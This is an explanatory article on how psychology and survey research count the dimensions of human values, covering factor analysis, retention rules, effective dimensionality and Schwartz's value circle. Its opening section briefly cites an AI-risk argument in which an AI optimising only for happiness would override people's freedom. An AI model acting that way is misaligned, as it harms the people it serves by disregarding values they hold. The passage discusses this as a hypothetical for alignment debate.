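# How many dimensions human values have: evidence from psychology and survey research

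## How researchers count the dimensions of values

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person considers important across situations, such as security or freedom. Researchers study values mostly by giving people lists of questions or statements, called items, recording how strongly each person agrees, and looking for patterns in the answers. A few underlying dimensions, often between two and seven, tend to summarise much of how people's answers differ.

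Those small numbers bear on a debate about AI risk. Some arguments hold that human values impose many independent requirements on a powerful AI's goals, so a system that met most of them but missed one could still cause a terrible outcome. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that the entries do not reduce to one another. An AI that cared only about happiness would have no reason to keep people free once it found another way to make them happy. If a handful of factors captured everything people care about, the list of requirements would look much shorter than Frankena's. Whether few factors mean few requirements depends first on what a factor is and how researchers count them.

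### From answers to eigenvalues

Suppose 1,000 people rate six statements from 1 ("not like me") to 5 ("very like me"). Three statements are about security (living somewhere safe, having a steady income, keeping the country free from threats) and three are about freedom (choosing one's own work, forming one's own opinions, going where one likes). The answers fill a table with 1,000 rows and six columns.

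For any two columns a researcher can compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The recipe is short. Take one person's answers to both items, express each as a distance from that item's average (in units of the item's standard deviation, its typical distance from the average), multiply the two, and then average these products over everybody. A positive result means that people who rate one item highly tend to rate the other highly too, and zero means no straight-line relation. Six items make fifteen pairs, and the full set of correlations forms the correlation matrix. In this invented case, items from the same group correlate at 0.5 and items from different groups at 0.1:

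| | Safe | Income | Threats | Work | Opinions | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opinions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Movement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rest of the analysis uses only the correlation matrix, which describes how people differ from one another. An item that everyone rated 5 would drop out because it has no variance to correlate. The same items can also give a different matrix when a researcher correlates national averages instead of individual ratings.

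A researcher can treat each person as a point in a space with one axis for every item. Together the points form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. The first principal direction is the one along which people spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as items. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. If the researcher has scaled every item to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so an eigenvalue of 2.3 means that one direction accounts for as much variance as 2.3 items.

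The six-item case is simple enough to work out by hand. The first direction gives all the items equal weight, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.3. It separates people who call everything important from people who call little important. The second direction counts the security items as positive and the freedom items as negative, so its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.7. It separates people who lean towards security from people who lean towards freedom. The other four directions, two independent ones for each group, are contrasts within a group, such as caring more about a safe neighbourhood than about a steady income. Each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The eigenvalues add up to 2.3 + 1.7 + 2.0 = 6, the number of items, and the first two directions account for 4 of those 6 units, or 67% of the variance.

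### Components, factors and maps

Principal component analysis involves little more than this. The researcher keeps the first few directions, now called components, and scores each person on them. A component is a weighted sum of the items and does not depend on a theory of why they go together.

Exploratory factor analysis adds a causal claim. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, write the model as

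Yⱼ = λⱼ₁η₁ + λⱼ₂η₂ + … + εⱼ

where Yⱼ is the answer to item j, the η's are the unobserved factors, which all the items share, the λ's are loadings (how strongly each factor influences this item), and εⱼ is whatever belongs to the item alone. The factors have to explain the correlations between items. They do not have to explain all the variance of any one item. In the example two factors do this perfectly: each item loads 0.71 on its own group's factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.2. Within a group that gives 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and across groups 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Half of every item's variance stays in the leftover term. So the two factors account for 50% of the total where the two components carried 67%, because the components soak up some of the variance that belongs to single items. van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, complain that applied researchers frequently confuse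 the two methods, and anyone comparing percentages between published studies has to check which one produced them.

After settling the number of factors, the analyst still has to choose the axes, because two factors define a plane and the axes can be turned within it. Before rotation, every item in the example loads 0.62 on the first component and either 0.53 or −0.53 on the second. After the axes are turned by 45 degrees, each item loads 0.81 on one axis and 0.06 on the other. The two axes still define the same plane and explain 67% of the variance, but their interpretation changes from "overall importance, plus security against freedom" to "security, and freedom". Varimax, a common rotation, keeps the axes at right angles, while an oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) uses Promax, which starts with axes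 at right angles and then relaxes that constraint. Rotation never changes the number of factors, but two teams can choose different rotations and give the same plane quite different labels.

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance how many factors there are and which items belong to each, then tests how well that model reproduces the correlations between items, preferably in a new sample. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire on whether users feel that an AI system shares their values. They first explored 518 sets of answers to 103 items and settled on two factors. They then tested a two-factor model on 259 new people, and it fit well, with a comparative fit index of 0.969 (1 is perfect).

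Of the 103 original items, Hegemann and colleagues dropped 32 for loading too weakly on either factor, 56 for loading on both, and two more at the confirmatory stage. This is sensible practice for building a short, reliable scale. But the good fit applies only to the 13 remaining items, which were chosen because they matched a two-factor pattern, so it gives little information about how many dimensions the original pool contained.

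Multidimensional scaling draws a map instead of extracting factors. The analyst turns correlations into dissimilarities (the higher the correlation, the smaller the dissimilarity), and a computer places the items as points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) does this for the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's revised list. It uses 171 pairwise correlations derived from a language model's numerical representations of the items and shows the result in two dimensions. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, usually two so that the map fits on a page, and then has to ask how much flattening distorts the distances. Even the six-item example does not fit on a page exactly. Each freedom item is equally far from all three security items, but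 a flat page has only one spot equally far from the three corners of a triangle, and the three freedom items need separate spots. A flat map would show two clear clusters but get some of the distances wrong.

### Rules for choosing the number of factors

None of these methods determines the number of factors by itself. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules for choosing that number, and most published counts rely on a few of them.

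The Kaiser rule, the oldest of the common methods, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above one, on the argument that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single item. In the example, the eigenvalues of 2.3 and 1.7 pass and the four of 0.5 fail, so the rule gives two factors. A review that Cosemans and colleagues cite found this rule in 55% of studies. van der Eijk and Rose attribute its popularity partly to software that applies it by default and partly to the relief of not having to make a judgement. Methodologists reject it almost unanimously. Even in pure noise, sampling error pushes some eigenvalues above one, and more of them exceed one as the number of items grows. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, cite a simulation in which the Kaiser rule gave too many factors in 89.87% of 10,000 artificial datasets.

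The scree plot is almost as common, at 46% in the same review. The researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the elbow where the curve stops falling steeply and levels off, and keeps only the factors before it. In the example, the drop from 1.7 to 0.5 is easy to see. In real data, the curve often bends gently in several places, so two careful people can read it differently. However, van der Eijk and Rose note that the method does well on simulated data.

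Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of one with thresholds simulated from random data. A computer generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real data, and computes their eigenvalues. The researcher compares the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on, and stops when the real value no longer exceeds the random average (or, more strictly, the 95th percentile). *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale* reports that the first five eigenvalues were 14.97, 1.51, 0.57, 0.36 and 0.15 and the random thresholds were 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, so four factors pass. The thresholds are below one because this version of the procedure leaves out the variance that belongs to single items. The fourth factor passes with only about a fortieth of the variance of the first, because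 the rule tests only whether a factor exceeds what chance would produce.

Golino and Epskamp introduced exploratory graph analysis, which counts factors without eigenvalues. It treats the items as nodes in a network and links two of them if they still correlate after controlling for all the other items. In the six-item example, these partial correlations are 0.33 within a group and 0.02 across groups. A statistical penalty sets very small partial correlations to exactly zero, and an algorithm then looks for clusters of densely linked nodes. The number of clusters is the number of factors, which is again two in this example. The method needs no rotation because it assigns each item directly to a cluster.

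Every rule gives two factors for the tidy example, but the rules can disagree on real questionnaires. For their 103 items, Hegemann and colleagues got eight factors from the Kaiser rule, six from parallel analysis and two from the scree plot. They kept two, reasoning that a large pool of overlapping items produces many small factors without a stable meaning. *Choosing k*, a guide to the statistical software package ackwards, runs several rules on 25 personality items answered by 875 people and gets four, five or six factors depending on the rule. The same rules all give four on artificial data built with four cleanly separated factors.

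The disagreement arises partly because the rules have different aims. Parallel analysis tests whether a dimension is stronger than chance would produce, and with enough respondents even a trivial dimension will pass. The scree plot is used to find dimensions that stand out from the rest. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue that finding the approximately correct number of factors and finding the number most likely to replicate in a new sample are separate goals, often with different answers.

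Rules that rely on eigenvalues can also undercount when factors correlate strongly with each other, because most of the shared variance goes into the first direction and little is left for the others. Zopluoglu and Davenport (2017) criticize parallel analysis for this reason in *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment*. In Golino and Epskamp's simulations with four factors that correlated at 0.7, only exploratory graph analysis recovered all four, and it did so every time with samples of 5,000.

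The answer format can make researchers find too many dimensions. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 datasets of five-point agree/disagree items that all reflected the same dimension, and found that the usual procedures very often reported more than one. This happens when items differ in popularity. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and nearly everyone disagrees with another, coarse answer categories shrink the correlation between them. In one case they cite, a true correlation of 0.75 appeared as 0.25. The analysis then sorts popular items into one factor and unpopular ones into another, even though both measure the same thing. This could easily happen in value questionnaires, where few people will call their family's safety unimportant.

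The number of dimensions also depends on how broadly researchers define them. *Revisiting the IPIP-NEO Personality Hierarchy with Taxonomic Graph Analysis* applies a network method to 300 personality items answered by 149,337 people and finds 28 narrow dimensions, which group into 6 broader ones and then into 3. None of these numbers is more correct than the others. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, recommends combining theory, parallel analysis and the scree plot, and reporting the result of every rule the researcher tried. Many older studies report only one count, based on one rule.

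### Effective dimensionality

Every one of those rules returns a whole number and throws the rest of the variance away. Del Giudice, in *Effective Dimensionality*, sets out an alternative that keeps all of it. The effective dimensionality of a dataset is the number of uncorrelated, equally variable dimensions that would give the same overall spread of eigenvalues. It need not be a whole number. To compute it, divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of them all, so that the resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1 in the way that probabilities do. Del Giudice recommends two indices:

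n₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

n₂ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The exponent of n₁ is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are distributed. Both indices equal the number of items if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if one direction accounts for all the variance. With three equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, both give 3, and if one of the three shrinks a little, both fall to between 2 and 3. Because n₂ squares the eigenvalues, it gives more weight to the large ones and usually comes out lower. Del Giudice treats n₁ as the general-purpose estimate and n₂ as a conservative lower bound. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a survey study from 2026, uses n₂ under the name "participation ratio", and *SimPol* (2026), a study of political opinions in European countries, uses n₁, which it calls the "effective rank".

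For the six items, the squared eigenvalues are 5.29, 2.89 and four values of 0.25, which add up to 9.18, so n₂ = 36 / 9.18 = 3.9. The shares of the variance are 0.383, 0.283 and four values of 0.083. Their entropy is 1.55, which gives n₁ = 4.7. Only two principal directions have eigenvalues above one, and they account for 67% of the variance. The data still spread out as widely as about four or five independent dimensions would, because the four smaller directions together account for the remaining third.

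The list of questions affects these indices too. Suppose the researcher writes ten items for each group instead of three and the correlations stay at 0.5 and 0.1. There are still two factors, with eigenvalues of 6.5 and 4.5, but n₂ rises to 6.0 and n₁ to 10.6 because each new item adds some variance of its own.

Del Giudice separates effective dimensionality from intrinsic dimensionality, which is the smallest number of variables that would accurately describe the important features of the data. The rules for choosing factors are meant to estimate intrinsic dimensionality. For example, points scattered on a flat sheet hanging in a room have an intrinsic dimensionality of 2. If they bunch up along a diagonal of the sheet, their effective dimensionality drops towards 1, but their intrinsic dimensionality stays at 2. So neither number is an approximation of the other. Effective dimensionality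 can be larger when the data contain many minor dimensions or noise, or smaller when the major dimensions correlate.

Political opinions can have a low effective number of dimensions even when they cover many separate issues. *SimPol* cites earlier work suggesting that dimensionality falls as polarisation rises, because people's positions on separate issues line up. Even when people's views on taxes and immigration line up, a government still has to settle both issues.

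### What measurement error does

People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently on a bad day. Such error adds variance that no two items share. Correlations shrink, the eigenvalues become more equal, and the estimate of effective dimensionality goes up. (Small samples distort in the opposite direction: they exaggerate the largest eigenvalues, so the estimate comes out too low.)

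If researchers know the reliability of two measures, meaning the proportion of each measure's variance that is not error, they can correct the correlation between them for measurement error. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Del Giudice's illustration, a correlation of 0.30 between measures with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 becomes 0.40.

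In the six-item example, half of each item's variance is in the leftover term ε. If all of that half is error, each item has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlations are 1.0 within a group and 0.2 across groups, and n₂ falls from 3.9 to 1.9. If none of it is error, and people care about a steady income for reasons unrelated to safe streets, n₂ stays at 3.9. The correlation matrix is the same in both cases, and factor analysis puts error and item-specific content into the same term, so researchers cannot tell the two cases apart by counting factors. They need further evidence, which they could get by asking the same people again some weeks later to see whether the leftover part of their answers is stable.

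### A worked case with 617,180 people

Del Giudice applied the indices to personality data from 617,180 people in the United States who had filled in a 120-item questionnaire online. Personality traits are not values, but the method is the same and few value surveys come near this size. The questionnaire covers the five broad domains of the standard model (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each divided into six narrower facets. The facets of extraversion, for example, are friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement seeking and cheerfulness. Each of the 30 facet scores is the average of four items.

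If the five domains were independent and captured all the variation in the 30 facets, the facets' effective dimensionality would be 5. The observed facet scores gave n₁ = 17.47 and n₂ = 10.78. The sample is so large that chance barely affects the eigenvalues, but measurement error does distort them. Del Giudice corrected for this error in two ways. One uses Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well the items within a scale agree. The other fits a confirmatory factor model to the individual items and uses the correlations it implies between error-free facets.

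| Correlations among the 30 facets | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 17.47 | 10.78 |
| Corrected with Cronbach's alpha | 12.23 | 7.54 |
| From the factor model | 10.35 | 6.47 |

Correcting for error lowers the estimate by up to 40%, so raw figures can be considerably too high, but the corrected n₁ is still well above five. Parallel analysis of the same data suggested six components or eight factors, so both the indices and the retention rules give more dimensions than the number of domains the questionnaire was designed to measure. Del Giudice doubts that error explains the gap between those six to eight dimensions and the corrected figure of about ten, since the correction has already removed error. The extra dimensions may reflect content specific to single facets, or they may include meaningful traits that the first six to eight miss. To support the second explanation, Del Giudice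 cites earlier work that found ten "aspects" of personality at a level between facets and domains.

If the factor model assigns items to the wrong facets, the corrected figure of 10.35 is off by an unknown amount. The questionnaire's designers also chose 30 facets, so no index can exceed 30, however people respond. Any differences between the four items within a facet were lost before the analysis began.

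The count also varies with who answers. In a second analysis, Del Giudice computed n₁ for just the five domain scores in 55 countries, correcting for measurement error and sample size. The average was 4.15 out of 5, but countries ranged from 2.11 in Tanzania to 4.95 in France. Some of that range may exist because the questionnaire works less well in some countries than in others, since the corrections used one set of reliabilities for each world region rather than for each country.

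## Questionnaires on personal values: Schwartz's circle

Most psychologists who study personal values use a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, along with a test of it in 20 countries. Its best-known version has ten values and two axes. Researchers using closely related questionnaires have also reported four, seven and nineteen values, and the theory allows for much of that variation.

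### Ten values and two axes

Schwartz wanted a set of values that people in every society would recognise. He reasoned that all people have to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with others, and help their groups survive. From these three demands he derived ten values, each defined by the goal it expresses. The definitions below paraphrase those in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012). The rows follow the order of the circle, so the last value is next to the first.

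| Value | Goal | Quarter of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Border of self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
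| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |

One axis runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. The layout reflects a theory about which goals people can pursue together. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, while refusing does the reverse. Freedom and obedience conflict because situations like this repeatedly force a choice between them, even though the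 words are not antonyms. A person who rated both very highly would often feel torn. Schwartz argued that most people therefore come to favour one side of the circle. If so, neighbouring values should correlate positively across people, and opposite values weakly or negatively.

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks people to rate 56 or 57 abstract values, depending on the version, as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling, so he later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich or someone who looks for adventures, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers use versions with 21, 40 and 57 items.

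### Nineteen slices of a continuum

Schwartz never regarded ten as the true number of values. In 1992 he wrote that his "theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and that a better division might replace it. He compares the circle to a colour wheel because each motivation shades into the next. Two coordinates locate every hue on a colour wheel, whether it is divided into six named colours or sixty. Similarly, researchers can divide the value circle into two, four, ten or more parts without changing the number of axes.

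The axes are also partly a matter of choice. Schwartz uses both the original pair and a pair rotated by 45 degrees, which contrasts personal with social focus (concern with outcomes for oneself or for others) and growth with self-protection.

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values. They looked for parts of the ten original definitions that could stand alone, then checked these candidates against maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and against four earlier factor-analytic studies. They split self-direction into thought and action, and universalism into concern for justice, protection of nature, and tolerance. They split benevolence, security, conformity and power into two values each. The definition of stimulation names excitement, novelty and challenge, but they kept it as one value because items for all three lay close together on the maps. They also added two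 values to fill gaps in the circle, placing face (guarding one's public image) between power and security, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

There could also be more than nineteen values. The team suspected that health was a separate value, since the health item lay far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples. They left it out because its meaning seemed to vary between cultures.

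They then tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries with a new 57-item questionnaire. A confirmatory model with 19 factors fell short on one of three fit measures. After the team dropped nine items and moved another to a different value, the comparative fit index reached 0.915 in the samples that used a six-point scale and 0.892 in those that used an eleven-point scale. As with the questionnaire on AI and shared values in the previous section, a good fit after pruning is less informative about the original pool of items. The correlations between the factors are more informative. The 171 pairs had an average correlation of 0.18 in the six-point samples, and none exceeded 0.80, so none of the 19 values merely duplicates another.

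The maps mostly agreed. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region. But the criteria were fairly lenient, because the borders between regions could bend and a three-item region could enclose one stray item. Benevolence and universalism also swapped places from the predicted order in all 15 samples. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2012) found the same swap among 10,439 people in Poland.

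Researchers can divide the circle more finely only if the questionnaire items can separate neighbouring values. The European Social Survey, a large biennial survey, uses the 21-item version, which has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. This version separates only seven values. According to Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, early factor models of these data gave correlations between neighbouring values that were close to 1 or even above it. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can when a model corrects for measurement error, and such an estimate means that the items do not separate the two values. Some researchers therefore merged the neighbouring values. Since the 40-item version separates all ten values, the figure of seven probably reflects the length of the questionnaire more than how Europeans think.

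### Subtracting each person's average

Some people rate nearly every value highly, while others give few high ratings. Researchers usually remove this difference by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. If someone rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, the average is 5 and the centred scores are +1, 0 and −1. A second person who answers 4, 3 and 2 gets the same scores. Centred scores therefore show a person's priorities among values, but not how much that person cares about values overall. Schwartz defends centring by arguing that people use rating scales differently and that trade-offs between values drive behaviour.

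In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), Borg and Bardi measured what centring removes in six samples, the largest with 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the raw ratings of the ten values were positive. People's average ratings correlated at 0.978 or higher with their scores on the first principal component, so centring does almost the same thing as deleting that component, which carried between 27% and 46% of the variance.

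In the six-item example from the previous section, centring removes exactly the first direction, overall importance. The contrast between security and freedom is then the only large direction left, so a researcher would find one dimension with centring and two without it.

Centring also creates some opposition between values, because each person's centred scores must add up to zero. Ten equally variable values will therefore correlate at −0.11 on average, however people answer. But this does not determine which values oppose each other, and the circle also appears in raw ratings. Borg and Bardi found that centring mainly makes the circle rounder. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, the distortion in the European sample fell from 0.101 with raw ratings to 0.045 with centred ones. Maps without that constraint fit slightly worse after centring.

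A person's average rating may be noise caused by acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with any statement. Borg and Bardi suggest that part of it is "value-guidedness", the degree to which a person lives by any values at all. In the European sample, people with higher averages reported a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and felt more positive about themselves (0.24). This evidence is weak, because people who tend to agree with everything may also agree with flattering statements about themselves. But if value-guidedness is real, the two axes leave out the largest single difference between people's ratings.

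### The circle within single persons

Correlations across people can show that those who care more than average about stimulation care less than average about conformity, but they can't show that any one person's ratings follow the circle.

To test that, researchers use unfolding, a method that places values and people on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from the others. Someone near stimulation should then also rate hedonism and self-direction fairly highly, and conformity low. The method has to reproduce ten ratings using only two coordinates per person, and it doesn't force the values into a circle.

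Borg, Bardi and Schwartz had already tried this on centred ratings from five of their six samples: a representative group of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults, two groups of British students and one of Iranian students. The values formed a circle in all five, largely in the predicted order, and most individuals fit the map well. The computer places the values using everyone's ratings at once, so the result shows that individuals fit a shared circle, but not whether some of them would have a differently ordered circle of their own.

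With raw ratings, the same method needs a third dimension. The ten values still lie close to a plane, with about 3.5% of their spread outside it on average. People lie at different distances from that plane, and each person's distance corresponds closely to their average rating.

The circle also describes how an individual's values change over time. Bardi and colleagues ran four longitudinal studies, the first with 811 pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries who filled in the 40-item questionnaire twice. When one value became more important to a person, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise slightly and its opposites tended to fall. Comparing different people at a single point in time could not have shown this.

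### The test in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) ran the largest test of the 19 values, collecting answers to a revised 57-item questionnaire from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 languages. Most of the samples were convenience samples, and many had an average age in the early twenties.

The four quarters of the circle were reliable in every group, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.84. The 19 narrow values averaged 0.70. Fifteen of them passed a threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 groups, but self-direction of thought did so in only 35, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4. Part of the gap arises because alpha rises with the number of items, and each narrow value has three items while each quarter has between 9 and 18.

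Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether people distinguish neighbouring values by fitting a separate confirmatory factor model to each quarter of the circle. They kept the quarters separate so that the conflict between opposite values would not affect the comparison of neighbours. The table shows the number of groups, out of 49, in which each model passed three common tests of fit.

| Quarter | Narrow values | CFI above 0.90 | RMSEA below 0.08 | SRMR below 0.06 |
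|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Conservation | 6 | 42 | 47 | 41 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 38 | 22 | 36 |

The model is weakest for self-enhancement, which covers achievement, power over people and power through resources. In more than half of the groups, it did not separate these three values cleanly. Part of the reason is how the items are worded. The achievement items about having ambitions and being successful are closer to each other than to the third, which is about other people recognising one's achievements and overlaps with power in some groups. The model fit better in groups with a higher score on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, schooling and life expectancy (the correlation with the CFI was 0.55). Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that people who live with scarcity have less reason to distinguish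 kinds of self-interest.

The self-enhancement model passed in all 49 groups after the researchers added extra links between items wherever a group's data fit poorly without them. That is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because they chose the links to fix misfits they had already found. Testing the four quarters of the circle in separate models also cannot show whether a value in one quarter is distinct from its neighbour in the next, such as face from power through resources.

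To map the values, Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings, pooled the groups with equal weight and fixed the number of dimensions at two. All 19 values appeared in the theoretical order. By then the theory had been revised to place benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to humility, as the 2012 data had suggested, so the match confirms the revised prediction. They then compared each group's own map with the pooled one, using an index that equals 1 for identical maps. On the first dimension, which contrasts social with personal focus, all 49 groups scored above 0.90. On the second, which contrasts growth with self-protection, 40 groups scored above 0.90, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85.

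### A ranking that most groups share

Most of these groups also rank the values in a similar order of importance. Schwartz and Cieciuch report each group's centred averages, so a value at zero is of average importance among that group's values. The median across groups was 0.79 for caring for people close to oneself and 0.73 for being dependable towards them. Self-direction followed at about 0.6. The three lowest were tradition at −0.72, power through resources at −1.33 and power over people at −1.40. Groups at the 75th percentile for either power value rated it lower than groups at the 25th percentile for tradition rated tradition. An older survey of the ten original values in 62 countries gave much the same order.

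Factor counts don't measure this agreement. If everyone's rating of benevolence rose by the same amount and their ratings of power stayed the same, the eigenvalues would not change.

Results from China match the bottom of the ranking but not the top. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. Both power values came last in every age group. The stability of society ranked first overall, and caring for people close to oneself came second. About 70% of the participants whose age and sex were known were 20 or younger, so the Chinese ranking describes adolescents better than adults.

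Earlier tests of the circle in China had given mixed results. *The circular structure of values* (2018) reanalysed six Chinese samples, five of which fit the theory rather poorly, and then found the expected circle among 10,652 university students. Wang and colleagues also found the four quarters arranged as predicted, but some of the 19 values were out of place. Dependability, which the theory places next to caring, lay opposite it, between self-enhancement and conservation. Both kinds of security lay close to universalism.

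Wang and colleagues attribute the first shift to the role of trustworthiness in Chinese culture, where keeping one's word is both a duty and a route to success. Measurement error could also explain it, since the three dependability items had an alpha of only 0.55. But an earlier Chinese study also found a strong correlation between dependability and achievement, which makes pure chance less likely. If the shift is real, a two-dimensional map can fit the data in two countries even though the same value conflicts with different values in each.

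### Countries where one axis nearly disappears

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, tried to replace maps with a stricter test. Readers judge maps partly by eye, and earlier research had found that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circular pictures. So they fitted a mathematical model in which the correlation between two values falls steadily as the angle between them grows. Before fitting it, they sorted 318 correlation matrices, from 88 studies with 251,239 people, into eight clusters with similar patterns.

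Three clusters fit the model, and their values were mostly in the predicted order. Another cluster also fit statistically, but all ten values fell within one half of the circle, and even the most distant pair correlated at 0.62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that a general factor, possibly a response habit, influenced the answers in that cluster.

Two clusters clearly did not fit the circle. One consisted almost entirely of European Social Survey data, mostly from Eastern Europe. The other mixed many regions and included seven of the eight matrices from sub-Saharan Africa. In both, openness and self-enhancement bunched on one side, with conservation and self-transcendence on the other.

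Steinmetz and colleagues call this pattern a two-factor solution, while Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, call it one-dimensional. The descriptions are compatible because two groups of values produce two factors, as security and freedom did in the six-item example, but lie at opposite ends of a single line on a map or after centring. Either way, the second axis is missing, because people who favour novelty also favour status, and people who favour tradition also favour the welfare of others.

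Strack and Dobewall measured how strong each axis is in 98 national samples from 33 countries, collected by the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2008. They divided the variance of the 21 items among a general tendency to rate everything alike, the contrast between personal and social focus, and the contrast between growth and self-protection.

| Source of variance | Lowest sample | Average | Highest sample |
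|---|---|---|---|
| General rating tendency | 12% | 19% | 32% |
| Personal against social focus | 10% | 19% | 29% |
| Growth against self-protection | 2% | 11% | 22% |

The growth axis was strongest in Austria and weakest in Turkey. It stayed below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, and the Kaiser rule would drop a factor from a 21-item questionnaire below about that level. Among samples from the same survey round, the axis's strength correlated at 0.76 with an index of economic and social development. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* similarly concludes from several surveys that the contrast between social and personal focus organises values in most countries, while the contrast between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in richer ones.

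There are two reasons to be cautious about calling these countries one-dimensional. First, Strack and Dobewall used the same two axes for every country, with positions estimated from the pooled European data. A low figure therefore means that this second axis is weak, and a different one could go unnoticed. Second, the general rating tendency was strongest where the growth axis was weakest (a correlation of −0.71). People who give similar answers to every item reveal few contrasts, even if they would make them in real decisions. Still, the second axis is weaker in the answers from those samples, so having two dimensions is not a constant of human psychology.

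### Why a perfect circle can have eight effective dimensions

Strack and Dobewall's three sources explain, on average, at most half of the variance in the 21 items. The effective dimensionality of the data depends heavily on the unexplained variance, which a map of the circle does not show.

In a hypothetical example, 19 values are spaced evenly around a circle. Each value's position accounts for 40% of its variance, and it shares the other 60% with no other value. The correlation between any two values is 0.4 times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.38 for neighbours and −0.39 for the most distant pairs. A two-dimensional map based on the order of the correlations would reproduce the circle without distortion.

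Each of the two directions that form the circle has an eigenvalue of 0.4 × 19/2 + 0.6 = 4.4. The other 17 have eigenvalues of 0.6, and the total is 19. The Kaiser rule and the scree plot would both give two factors. The indices of effective dimensionality give much more:

n₂ = 19² / (2 × 4.4² + 17 × 0.6²) = 361 / 44.84 = 8.1

and n₁ comes to 12.6. Changing the 40% changes both indices and leaves the map exactly as it was:

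| Variance from position on the circle | n₂ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 40% | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In a real questionnaire, part of the unshared 60% would be measurement error. If each value had a reliability of 0.70, the average that Schwartz and Cieciuch report, error would account for half of that 60%. Correcting for it lowers n₂ to 5.0 and n₁ to 8.8, both still well above two.

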